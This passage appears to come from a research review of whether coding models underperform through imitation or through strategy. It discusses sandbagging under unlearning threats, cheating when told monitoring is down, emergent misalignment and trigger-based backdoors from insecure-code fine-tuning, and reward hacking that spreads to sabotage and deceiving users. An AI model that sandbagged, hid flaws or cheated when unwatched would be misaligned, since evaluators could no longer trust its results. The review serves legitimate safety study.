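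All of these models learned to fail by imitation. Tarun imitated code written in the style of a weaker programmer, and Cedar imitated a weaker model directly. But Tarun's failure is a trained habit that can be switched on and off. It isn't imitative underperformance, because Tarun writes worse code after a clean prompt.

Tarun suggests that the imitative and strategic explanations are less separate than they look. A model hiding its coding ability would have to make mistakes that a weaker programmer might make, and a model that has learned to continue all kinds of code has had a lot of practice at that. Skill at imitation could therefore make strategic underperformance harder to detect, but it doesn't explain why a model would underperform on purpose.

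### Models given a reason to fail

In *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, Chaudhary (2026) gave models a reason to do badly and measured the effect on several tests, including HumanEval. The models worked in a simulated file system with two files, one containing the test questions and the other describing what would happen after the test. The threatened consequence was unlearning, further training to remove an ability.

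The second file had three versions. The control version contained a warning that a low score would trigger unlearning, so a model had to do well to keep its abilities. A simple hand-written version reversed the threat, so that a score above 50% would trigger unlearning. For the optimised version, another language model repeatedly rewrote the threat to lower the score. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, all released in 2024.

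| Model | Control | Simple threat | Optimised threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 87.2% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 87.8% | 54.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.6% | 86.0% | 0.0% |

The simple threat caused no clear drop in any of the three models. This is probably the most informative comparison for the strategic explanation, because the control and the simple threat differ mainly in which scores lead to unlearning. A model that wrote code with its own future in mind should have done worse under the simple threat. With only 164 problems, the test could easily have missed a drop of a few points. Llama's score on easy arithmetic fell from 98.2% to 93.8% under the simple threat, which is more than chance would readily explain, so Chaudhary's claim that this threat had no effect on other tests isn't quite right.

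The optimised threats affected the models very differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku solved one fewer HumanEval problem than under the control, although its arithmetic score fell from 99.8% to 26.5%. GPT-4o-mini solved about a third fewer HumanEval problems, and Llama solved none.

Llama's score of zero needs careful interpretation. Chaudhary left a fourth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, out of the final results because it had scored 0% on HumanEval during optimisation and had apparently failed to produce valid answers. Llama had also scored 0% at that stage, but Chaudhary kept its results. Treating the two differently may be justified, since Llama's written reasoning usually described an intention to fail. Still, it would help to know how many of Llama's answers were programs that ran but returned a wrong result, and how many were not usable programs. Scoring zero is also an odd strategy, because a model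 that only needs to stay below a threshold can solve some problems, and a total failure is likely to attract attention.

GPT-4o-mini often planned a bug and then didn't write it. In one case, it planned in its reasoning to cut off the last character of the result, but submitted a correct function. Chaudhary counted 86 problems on which the model showed an intention to fail but wrote working code, and 50 on which it showed that intention and failed. The suggested explanation is that failing is easy when a model can pick another option, and harder when it has to write a program that runs.

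The count of intentions is probably too high. The 86 and the 50 add up to 136, which is every problem that GPT-4o-mini solved in the control condition, so the method detected an intention to fail in every case. It used another language model to read the reasoning, and it counted either strategic behaviour or mere awareness of the evaluation as intent. Reasoning that mentioned the threat and then settled on writing good code could have been counted among the 86.

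### Does swapping the reasoning reveal a motive?

The optimised prompts may have worked because the models were following an instruction, rather than because they were trying to preserve their abilities. Chaudhary tried to rule this out using 2,419 questions that GPT-4o-mini or Llama had answered correctly under the control and incorrectly under the optimised threat. For each question, Chaudhary replaced the model's written reasoning under the threat with its reasoning under the control, and checked whether the model then answered correctly.

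In 99.3% of cases, the original reasoning showed signs of sandbagging and replacing it restored the right answer. On HumanEval, this happened for all 50 of GPT-4o-mini's failures and 95.1% of Llama's 142. Chaudhary concludes that the models chose to fail for strategic reasons and were not just following instructions.

The experiment doesn't fully support the conclusion, because replacing the reasoning would work just as well on a model that was only obeying instructions. Suppose a prompt orders a model to write a broken function. The model reasons that it should add a bug because the user asked for one, and then adds it. If someone replaces that reasoning with a careful plan for a working function, the model will probably write the working function. The replacement text also tends to contain the solution, so the model has little left to do except write it down.

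The swap shows that the effect works through the model's reasoning. A model's reasoning can be an afterthought with no influence on its answer, but that seems rare here, so someone who read the reasoning would usually have seen the failure coming. But the swap doesn't show why the model reasoned that way.

One of Chaudhary's three other arguments against the instruction-following explanation is that the simple threat already contained an explicit instruction to underperform and had no effect. But the simple threat only described a consequence, while at least one of the published optimised prompts ordered the model, in capital letters, not to score above 10%. A model that ignored the threat and obeyed the order would be following instructions.

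Another argument for strategic underperformance is that the models' reasoning mentioned protecting their abilities and did not mention obeying the prompt. But the prompts were full of language about losing abilities, which weakens this evidence. A model that continues text in the style of its context would probably pick up that theme.

These models failed less often on some tasks than on others, which tells us something about their ability but is consistent with either strategic underperformance or following instructions. The remaining argument for strategy is that a model following instructions would fail equally often on easy and hard tasks, but obeying an instruction to fail can be difficult too. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Llama-3-8B didn't fall below chance even when told to choose the least likely option, while Qwen and Phi mostly did.

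A better experiment would keep the prompt the same and change what the model expects to happen. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on cheating in coding tasks. They gave DeepSeek V3.1 the goal of maximising its test score and told it to pursue that goal only when it believed there was no effective oversight. Each task had four tests, one of which expected a wrong result, so honest code could not pass them all, but a program with the expected answers written into it could.

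When the prompt said the monitoring system was down, the model cheated 16% of the time. After the researchers fine-tuned it on invented documents that made the outage more believable, it cheated 58% of the time on the same prompt. It never cheated in responses they classified as doubting the outage, or in any of its 100 attempts when the monitor was reported as active.

This is much closer to strategic behaviour, because the model's actions depended on what it believed about its situation. It is still an induced case, since the researchers supplied the goal and the rule about when to pursue it. The model also cheated to get a higher score, so this isn't an example of underperformance. And fine-tuning can change more than a belief. In a similar experiment with another model, Kimi K2.6, cheating also rose when the monitor was active, from 3% to 32%. But the same design could work for sandbagging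 on code. If documents that made the threat of unlearning more believable led a model to write more bugs, with no order to fail in the prompt, it would be hard to explain the result as obedience.

### Do induced cases say anything about spontaneous ones?

Summerfield and colleagues call for proper control conditions partly because of the 2024 paper. It found that a model gave more wrong answers when told to, which is consistent with models tending to follow instructions. That would be far less worrying for governments and developers. The same objection applies to the models in the paper that were trained to sandbag.

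The criticism also applies, in part, to experiments that use incentives. In one experiment that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, researchers told a model that its goal was to advance human progress through mathematical research. They also told it that it would not be deployed if more than half of its answers were correct. The model did worse on the test than it did without this information, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Cacioli cites the same research as evidence of spontaneous scheming. But the researchers supplied both the goal and the consequence, leaving the model to connect the two.

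The critics compare this kind of scenario to a model that is told to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. It might recommend either, and nobody would be alarmed. They argue that much of the alarm in the research comes from the story around the conflict. They also compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to violence.

The critics distinguish capability from propensity, and they can reasonably be answered in those terms: induced cases show what models are able to do. If no model could fail on purpose without being obvious about it, evaluators would have much less to worry about. The ability matters even if a model has no tendency to use it unprompted, because a dishonest developer could tell or train the model to fail a safety test.

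This reply works well for evaluators who don't trust a developer, but it is weaker as an argument about what models will do for their own reasons. Experiments that instruct a model to underperform test only whether it can, so showing that it tends to do so uninstructed requires separate evidence.

Even the ability to underperform deliberately on code varies between models. A threat that sharply reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's arithmetic performance barely changed its coding score. GPT-4o-mini planned bugs that it then failed to write. Tarun did write worse code, but its mistakes revealed that it was doing so deliberately. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones may be considerably better at it. The induced cases therefore show that some models can be made to write worse code than they are able to, but not how well a model could hide this in a realistic programming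 task.

### Coding tasks with no instruction to fail

None of these experiments documents spontaneous sandbagging in code. In the most direct search for it, a researcher tested Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, first with an artificial conflict and then with a much more ordinary one.

In the artificial version, the system prompt gave Claude the goal of serving American interests. Claude then learned by email either that the company was abandoning its America-first approach, or that a new AI with a global focus would replace it once it had completed a function successfully. Claude attempted each of eight functions 100 times in each situation. It often sabotaged the code openly, adding pointless delays and deliberate off-by-one errors, and it sometimes stated in comments that the code was intentionally slow.

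Most of the functions still passed their tests, probably because the tasks were easy. This is an induced case, since Claude received a goal and a clear threat to it. Comments that announce the sabotage are also a strange way to deceive an employer, and they look at least as much like Claude playing the part that the story suggests.

The second version contained no assigned goal and no threat. The researcher first asked Claude to choose between pairs of large companies 50,000 times and used the answers to rank 100 companies by how much it seemed to like them. Claude then wrote the same eight functions for files whose copyright notice named one of these companies. If Claude wrote worse code for companies it disliked, code quality should have followed the ranking.

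The obvious sabotage in the artificial scenario did not carry over to a task that looked like normal programming. The correlation between a company's rank and the share of tests passed was 0.03, and the correlations with running time and memory use were equally close to zero.

This evidence is useful, but the test is weak. A name in a copyright notice is easy to ignore and gives a model very little reason to act on any preference it has. The preferences may not be real, because Claude could have read the question as asking which company was the better investment. The functions were also easy, which left little room for the pass rate to vary. A test with harder tasks and a more serious conflict, but still no instruction or assigned goal, would be more informative.

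Evidence from outside coding is consistent with this. Before building their own deceptive models, Haroen and colleagues tested 13 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, in situations that offered a chance to misbehave. They were looking for an existing model that would reliably hide a goal while it thought it was being watched, but found none. The models either declined to misbehave, out of honesty, or misbehaved while acknowledging that they were being evaluated.

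The negative result is limited because the search did not cover the leading closed models and looked for hidden goals in general, not for deliberately bad code. Haroen and colleagues also note that good behaviour in such a test is not evidence of good intentions, because a model that detects signs of a trap has an incentive to behave well.

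## Which explanation fits the code evidence better?

A single piece of bad code rarely shows why a model wrote it, because deliberate mistakes can look like those of a weaker model, as they did in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Comparing code quality across different circumstances gives better evidence. The published results fit imitation better than strategy, but most of the experiments could not have detected strategic underperformance.

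### Where the predictions differ

If a model imitates, the quality of its code should rise and fall with the quality of the surrounding code. Flaws that could also occur in the new code should matter most, and a request for consistency should strengthen the effect. If a model underperforms strategically, the quality of its code should change with the consequences of a good result, even when the surrounding code stays the same.

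The first three results in this table come from Sun and colleagues, and the last two from Chaudhary.

| Prediction | Result | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Quality follows context in both directions | Secure neighbours helped all three agents, and insecure ones harmed all three | Imitation, fairly strongly |
| Relevant flaws matter most | Flaws that couldn't occur in the new service had small, inconsistent effects | Imitation, moderately |
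| A request for consistency strengthens the effect | The gap widened for all five agents in C and C++ projects | Imitation, weakly |
| Quality follows consequences | A simple threat caused no clear drop in coding scores | Imitation, weakly |
| Quality follows consequences | An optimised threat sharply lowered two of three models' coding scores | Neither clearly |

A fixed motive can't easily explain why agents write more secure code when the neighbouring code is secure. If an agent had a standing reason to write vulnerable code, a well-written service in the next folder would not remove that reason.

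A subtler strategy, in which the agent uses flawed code as cover, could fit better. A new vulnerability looks more like an ordinary mistake when the surrounding code is also insecure. Such an agent would therefore write more vulnerabilities in insecure repositories, mostly of the types already there, and a request for consistency would give it a better excuse. These predictions match all three results from Sun and colleagues.

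Strategic underperformance is still the less likely explanation. It requires a goal that vulnerable code would serve, and nothing in the tasks supplied one, so agents from three developers would all have to have already had such a goal. The agents also usually pointed out the vulnerability when the researchers asked them to review their code, though an agent that had planted it on purpose would have had reason to hide it. Their silence about it before the researchers asked fits either explanation.

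The request for consistency is weaker evidence than it looks. Sun and colleagues told the agents to explore how the repository's code was organised and then follow the same structure and style. The agents may simply have read more of the existing code, which could have led them to copy more of it.

The incentive results have a similar problem, because Chaudhary's optimised prompts changed much more than the consequences of a good score. Some included invented testimony, in broken sentences, from models that had supposedly lost their abilities. A model that only continues text might well fail after reading such a document, so even a large drop in scores under these prompts could be partly imitative.

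### What a comparison of contexts can't detect

Nothing in the Codex experiment gave the model a reason to fail, but comparing scores between conditions would not reveal deliberate failures that were equally common in both. Suppose Codex could solve 40% of problems after correct examples and 30% after buggy ones, but deliberately failed on a further 10% of problems in each condition. It would score 30% and 20%, and the gap would still be 10 points.

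The experiment therefore supports imitation as the cause of the gap it measured, but it couldn't have detected strategic underperformance. There was little reason to suspect strategy in a model trained only to predict text. The same limitation applies to tests of current agents, where it is more reasonable to suspect strategy.

The results from Sun and colleagues do limit how large a hidden loss could be in one condition. With secure related code and a security reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in every attempt, which rules out a constant loss on that measure. But the scoring in those projects was lenient, so the agent could have fallen short in other ways.

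### Do agents copy because users want consistency?

Programmers usually want new code to match existing code. An agent rewarded in training for pleasing users might therefore copy existing patterns because users want it to, rather than out of a habit left over from next-token prediction.

Following the conventions of insecure existing code is closer to imitation, since the agent still matches what it has been shown. It wouldn't be strategic underperformance, because the agent would match secure code just as consistently. The vulnerability is a side effect and serves no goal. Cases where a user clearly doesn't want the old pattern should distinguish convention-following from imitation. An agent that copies to please the user should stop, while one that continues patterns out of habit should keep copying.

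In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied choices where both options work, such as returning an identifier as a number or as text. With no examples to follow, all four agents preferred the same option in each of six such choices. When all the relevant existing code used the other option, the agents switched in 359 of 360 trials. Agents evidently follow existing code even when quality isn't at stake. But the prompt asked them to follow the code's conventions, so the result doesn't show how often they would do so unasked.

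The agents also changed their behaviour easily. When Zhu and colleagues added a written rule that named the preferred option and gave it priority over existing code, the agents wrote working code that used that option in 59 of 60 trials. They did so in 38 of 60 trials when shown a code example without a rule, and never without guidance. This favours convention-following, because agents with a stubborn habit should have broken the rule more often.

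The warnings in the study by Sun and colleagues worked less well, leaving gaps of 11 to 32 points. One likely reason is that these warnings were general, so the agent had to find the flaw itself, whereas Zhu and colleagues named the exact choice to change. An agent that hasn't noticed a missing check can't decide to add it, so the remaining gaps don't show that agents were unwilling to depart from the old code.

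*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) provides further evidence that copying isn't automatic. It covers projects in which AGENTS.md, a file of written instructions for coding agents, contradicts the existing code. Only about 4% of the agents' choices matched the code, but 91.4% did after the researchers added a single sentence. Without that sentence, one of the two agents, Codex CLI, rewrote existing code to match the instructions in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. A simple habit of continuing the surrounding code would not produce this behaviour.

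Convention-following explains the results of *Comment Traps* less well. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) cut a defective passage out of each of 1,000 Python files and put it back nearby as a comment, which a computer skips when it runs the program. They then had two coding assistants, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, fill the gap using GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On average, the assistants reproduced the original defect 21% to 25% more often than with no such comment, and up to 58% more often when the comment was in certain positions. Comments containing randomly chosen code without defects did less harm.

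Disabled code is hardly a convention. Labelling it "Vulnerable" made little difference, and telling the assistants not to refer to it reduced the defects by at most 21.84%. A user who gives that instruction doesn't want the old code, so Huang and colleagues provide some of the best evidence of copying that doesn't serve the user's wishes.

That evidence has two weaknesses. The comment contained the original solution for the hole, so it also showed the assistants what the missing code should do, and a reasonable programmer might have restored that solution. The models are also much older than the agents that Zhu and colleagues tested, and the tendency to continue patterns may be stronger in a tool that fills a hole in a file than in an agent that works from written requests. Both causes probably contribute to the gaps in insecure repositories, but no current experiment can measure how much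 each contributes.

### Do agents copy to save effort?

Reusing a nearby function is also easier than working out a new one. There is good evidence that agents settle for code they have some reason to doubt. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes cases where an agent considers a choice that meets a requirement, then commits to one that doesn't, for a reason it finds acceptable.

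In one task, an agent had to write a function that repairs a record's failed fields with new data and preserves the fields that were already right. It first considered the correct approach, applying the new data only to the failed fields, but then chose to merge all the data, which could overwrite good fields. In its reasoning, it called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code failed two of 69 tests. When the researchers had the agent report such choices before writing any code, it described merging as the "simplest implementation".

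Imitation doesn't explain this case, because the agent had worked out both options itself. Strategy doesn't explain it either. The agent preferred merging partly to keep an error message that the first design would have lost, but its corrected version kept the message and met the requirement, so it didn't need to fail the requirement to keep the message. Saving effort also explains only part of the behavior, since agents also reinterpreted requirements or decided that some situations would never arise.

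Wang and Zhang reduced such failures by asking agents to report these choices as if advising the people who wrote the task, and then to check each one against the task description. This raised the share of tasks that GPT-5.6-Luna solved from 44.3% to 50.2%, averaged over four runs. When asked instead to review its plan for mistakes, the model solved 44.2% in a single run. The agent could therefore have avoided some of its failures, so this is a gap between capability and output with a third kind of cause.

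It is harder to tell whether low effort explains the insecure repositories. A secure function is as easy to copy as an insecure one, so the explanation predicts the same difference between repositories as imitation does. Some details fit it less well:

- The neighbouring web services weren't needed for the task, so reading them was extra work.
- GLM 5.3 ran at its maximum reasoning setting and still had a gap of at least 25 points in the C and C++ projects.
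- When Huang and colleagues deleted the second half of each commented-out passage, the defects still rose by 10% to 32% on average. An assistant that has to write half of the flaw itself saves little by copying it.

This evidence isn't decisive, because reusing a neighbouring service's code does save work once an agent has read it, and a comparison between different models can't isolate reasoning effort. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) reports that more reasoning didn't improve models' patches when the repair instructions were wrong, but following a wrong instruction differs from copying a flawed file. A direct test would run one agent in the same insecure repositories at several reasoning settings. If low effort were the main cause, the gap should shrink as reasoning increased.

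### Did the agents know what they were doing?

The agents found these flaws on review, but they may not have noticed them while writing. People can miss errors in their own work and then find them when asked to look again.

The reasoning that Wang and Zhang quote is better evidence of what an agent knew at the time, because it shows the agent weighing both options beforehand. Sun and colleagues could read such reasoning only for GLM 5.3. A useful next step would be to search it for mentions of the vulnerability before the agent wrote the code. If the agent noticed the danger and copied the code anyway, that would suggest convention-following or satisficing. If the agent never mentioned the vulnerability, plain imitation would fit better. The reasoning would suggest strategy only if the agent gave a reason why the vulnerability itself was useful.

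The agents' own explanations, which mostly cited other code with a similar vulnerability, seem to offer a shortcut. How much weight they deserve depends on how well models explain themselves, which Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They had other models make these predictions with and without the explanation, and calculated

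gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Raising accuracy from 80% to 85%, for example, would be a gain of 25%, because it would remove a quarter of the errors. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, the gains from explanations ranged from 11% to 37%, so most of the observers' errors remained. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of the explanations misled every observer.

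In one of those cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

These cases were two-way choices about health, business and ethics, so the percentages may not carry over to code. But coding agents do give false accounts of their work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) documents 339 unfaithful claims, including faulty technical explanations. The researchers started from cases where a user had challenged an agent and the agent had backed down, so the collection can't show how common such claims are.

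The agents' explanations are therefore modest evidence of copying. The comparison between secure and insecure repositories is stronger evidence. If an agent really followed another function, changing that function should change the agent's code, and on average it did. Researchers could check task by task whether the agents that cited another function were the ones whose code became secure when that function did. Even a perfect match wouldn't rule out that agents used the flawed code as cover for deliberate flaws, since an agent doing so would have reason to give the same innocent explanation.

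### Varying the context and the incentive together

The cleanest comparison would vary both the quality of the existing code and the consequences of a good score.

| | Neutral incentive | Incentive against scoring well |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean context** | Baseline | Chaudhary's threats |
| **Flawed context** | The Codex experiment; Sun and colleagues | No known study |

No published experiment seems to have combined flawed code with an incentive to fail, although a limited search could easily miss one. Without that combination, researchers can't tell whether the two effects are independent. These invented pass rates show what different results might look like:

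| Pattern | Clean, neutral | Flawed, neutral | Clean, against | Flawed, against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 80% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Strategy only | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Both, independently | 80% | 60% | 65% | 45% |
| Flawed code as cover | 80% | 70% | 78% | 40% |
| Aiming for a 50% score | 80% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An interaction means the combined loss differs from the sum of the separate losses. In the "cover" pattern, flawed code alone lowers the score by 10 points, the incentive alone lowers it by 2, and both together lower it by 40. Such a model would sabotage its work mainly where the result could pass for an ordinary mistake. This would be especially worrying because evaluators who used only clean prompts would see almost nothing wrong.

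The combined effect can also be smaller than the sum of the separate effects. In the last row, each factor alone lowers the score by 30 points, and so do both together. This could happen if a model aims to stay at or below a certain score and has no need to add bugs when flawed context has already brought it there. A model with few successes left to lose could show much the same pattern. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would need to change the threshold and check whether the model's score changed with it.

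Small interactions need careful interpretation because they depend on whether losses are measured in percentage points or as proportions. Suppose flawed code and the incentive each independently remove a quarter of a model's successes. Starting from 80%, either one alone gives 60%, and both together give 45%. Adding the two losses in percentage points predicts 40%, so there appears to be a 5-point interaction, although there is none on the proportional scale. Researchers should choose the scale before they run the experiment.

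The experiment would also need a neutral incentive, which Chaudhary's study lacked. A fairer design would have three versions with nearly identical wording and no order to fail: one where a high score triggers the consequence, one where a low score does, and one where neither does.

The model would also have to believe the threat, and Haroen and colleagues' fine-tuning method might help with that. In their data-manipulation experiment, misbehaviour rose mainly when the prompt contained the cue that the documents supported, which suggests that the method changed a specific belief and not just the model's general readiness to misbehave. They also caution that finding no change doesn't rule out a hidden tendency, since the model may still not believe the story.

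Such an experiment would need to be fairly large. With 100 independent attempts in each of the four conditions and pass rates near 50%, the estimated interaction would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Sun and colleagues made 100 attempts per condition in the C and C++ projects, so a study of that size could probably detect the 28-point interaction in the "cover" example but would miss a much smaller one.

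## Can training on bad code give a model aims of its own?

In the experiments with insecure repositories, the flawed code was only in the context. It made the agents' next piece of code worse but did not change their weights, so the effect would not have carried over to a new session in a clean repository. Fine-tuning a model to write vulnerable code does change its weights, and the change persists in every later conversation, including those that have nothing to do with code. If the change included new aims, a model that learned to imitate flawed code during training could later underperform strategically.

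### Insecure code that the user didn't ask for

For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 6,000 short exchanges. In each one, a user asked for something ordinary, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant replied with code that contained a security vulnerability, without mentioning the flaw. The messages contained nothing about misalignment.

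The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote vulnerable code more than 80% of the time on requests held back from training. Outside coding, it sometimes claimed that AIs should enslave humans, and it gave malicious advice. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model. Betley and colleagues called this change in behavior outside coding emergent misalignment.

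In one control, the requests stayed the same but the assistant replied with secure code, and the resulting model showed no misalignment. In the other, the replies were still insecure, but the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. That model also gave no misaligned answers in the main evaluation.

The second control is more informative because both datasets train the model to write the same code. If practice at writing vulnerabilities were enough to cause the malicious answers, both models should have given them. But the code suggests different things about the assistant in each dataset. Marks and colleagues explain the result by asking what sort of character would give this reply to this request. An assistant that slips a vulnerability into a stranger's program is probably not both honest and competent, whereas writing one for a class is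 just being helpful.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model initially gives a 1% probability to the assistant being malicious, and a malicious assistant is 20 times as likely as an honest one to hide a vulnerability in its reply. One such reply raises the probability to about 17%, and a second raises it to about 80%. If the user had asked for the vulnerability, both kinds of assistant would supply it, so the probability would stay at 1%.

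By the same calculation, the probability should be almost 100% after 6,000 examples, yet the fine-tuned GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers to most of the questions. An assistant that is malicious only when it writes code would fit the training data just as well, so the model may have learned something between the two. One co-author suggested that the model learns to be misaligned when writing code and that this carries over to other situations. Consistent with this, the fine-tuned Qwen model gave misaligned answers about 5% of the time normally and about 7% when the question came in a code template.

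The result of the second control may also mean only that the model learned to misbehave when someone asks for insecure code, which the test questions never did. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports on models fine-tuned on insecure code with a system prompt that described the assistant as malicious and evil. The models looked aligned under ordinary prompts, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misaligned answers back, and even prompts about writing code did so to some degree. The training had still changed these models, and the system prompt used in training mostly limited when the change showed.

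Betley and colleagues produced a similar split on purpose. They trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger was present, and these models became misaligned only when it was present. An evaluator who didn't know the trigger would have seen an aligned model, even though the training didn't require the model to hide anything.

### How well does the effect replicate?

The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the original team picked because they produced interesting behaviour, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026). On the 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

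Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with more questions and more models. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, which separates emergent misalignment from the general damage that any fine-tuning can do. GPT-4o became more misaligned on all six of their tests. But only two of the 12 open-weight models showed the effect in both training runs, and three more showed it in one.

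Both consistent models had more than 200 billion parameters, and the effect correlated with size across all 13 models (r = 0.67). This suggests that size matters, but it isn't good evidence of a threshold at 200 billion, since Betley and colleagues found a small effect in a model with 32 billion. The models also come from different families, and the size of GPT-4o is an estimate from outside OpenAI.

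In the seven runs that showed the effect, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before the researchers could detect any broad misalignment. Stopping training early therefore avoided most of the problem, which shows that a model can learn to write insecure code without becoming detectably malicious in general. This delay doesn't fit well with the simple calculation above, in which the first few examples change the estimate most.

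Other researchers question how much low rates of misaligned answers show. *Position* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless but unusual preferences produced misaligned answers 4.5% to 5.9% of the time, close to the 4.0% that another group had found with misaligned code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) attributes an apparently rapid recovery from misalignment largely to the length of the training responses. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn that the usual scores depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds, and can fail to distinguish misalignment from a loss of ability. The effect in GPT-4o looks real, but a rate of a few percent in a small model could have several causes.

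Ordinary bad code seems much less harmful as training data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 vulnerable human-written functions from public repositories. While the model remained coherent, it gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. This is reassuring about models like Codex, which learned from large amounts of flawed human code. It fits the idea that apparent intent matters, since most programmers write vulnerabilities by accident. But the human functions also differed in style from code the model would write itself, so intent wasn't the only difference.

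### Why would the change spread beyond code?

Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, suggested that the fine-tuning method might be partly responsible. Betley and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves each weight matrix W as it is and learns a correction to it. Leaving out a scaling factor, the result is

W′ = W + BA

If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, B has 5,000 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 5,000 columns. The number r, called the rank, limits how much the correction can express. At rank 50, the correction contains 500,000 numbers, or 2% as many as W.

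Cundy's idea was that a model trained at low rank has too little capacity to easily learn writing insecure code as a separate skill. It would be easier to strengthen a malicious character that the model already knows from pre-training, which would write insecure code anyway. Misalignment should then be low at very small ranks, where the model learns little, highest at intermediate ranks, and lower again at large ones.

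Cundy tested 18 ranks from 2 to 512 on the same Qwen model, with three runs at each. Misalignment did peak at a rank of about 50, while performance on the insecure code kept improving with rank. But the overall misalignment rate was only about 2%, most of it came from two questions, and some remained at high ranks. Cundy also had to compress the model for ranks above 192, which could have contributed to the decline there. The result justifies a larger experiment but doesn't establish the explanation.

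Wang and colleagues looked for the malicious character inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations down into separate features. They checked which features became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. The most influential, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that persona features gave similar control over four open-weight models, with misalignment rates of up to 62%.

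*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes a model's existing alignment and adds nothing new. Erosion can't fully explain the misalignment, because Wang and colleagues found about as much of it in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. But it may still contribute, since Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models best aligned at the start lost the most alignment.

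### Learning to cheat on coding tasks

Few developers would train an assistant on hidden vulnerabilities, but many reward models for passing unit tests. A model may then learn reward hacking, which means earning the reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. For example, the code it writes might exit with a success signal before any test runs.

In November 2025, a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research reported that learning this kind of cheating can also lead a model to misbehave in other ways. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), in which Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the study on open models, describes the original method. MacDiarmid's team gave a model knowledge of some possible cheats, either through invented documents in its training text or through hints in the prompt,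 then trained it on real coding environments from Anthropic's own reinforcement learning. In unrelated tests, models that had learned to cheat sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious actors and reasoned about harmful goals, according to Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026).

Ordinary safety training only partly helped. As *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises the study, the models then behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks. Jose and Stastny report that the most reliable remedy was a system prompt during training that described the cheating as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but it did not develop the wider misbehaviour. This closely resembles the control with the security class, since the training rewards the same behaviour but the behaviour means something different.

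Later results are mixed. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. The models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, but a prompt that approved of the cheating kept their misalignment scores close to those of models that never cheated. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo and GPT-OSS models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. These models often learned to cheat, but their misalignment was inconsistent. In one of the worst cases, the overall misalignment rate was 12.8%, mostly from a single test in which the model could frame a colleague. They also saw no clear benefit from approving of the cheating, but they made only one training run per prompt and used a setting that they later suspected of reducing misalignment. Jose and Stastny made five runs per condition, so their results are better evidence on this point.

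Wang and colleagues found a narrower effect. Their versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini that cheated on unit tests scored 0% on the main misalignment test. However, both deceived users more often and were more willing to remove safety checks when doing so helped with their task.

Before any of this training began, Jose and Stastny also tried to change what cheating meant to the model by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model defended this view even when challenged, but after learning to cheat it became more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. By contrast, *Alignment midtraining for animals* says that documents separating cheating from bad behaviour had stopped cheating from spreading to other bad behaviour in Anthropic's study. The reason for the difference is unclear. The Llama model's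 stated views on cheating were a poor guide to how learning to cheat would change it.

### Has the model learned a character or acquired a goal?

These results have two main possible explanations. Training may have changed which character the model plays, so that it answers as a malicious assistant would, or it may have given the model goals that guide its choices. The persona features support the first explanation, and so does some of the models' written reasoning. After Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini for insecure code, it sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its reasoning, whereas the original model had often referred to itself as ChatGPT.

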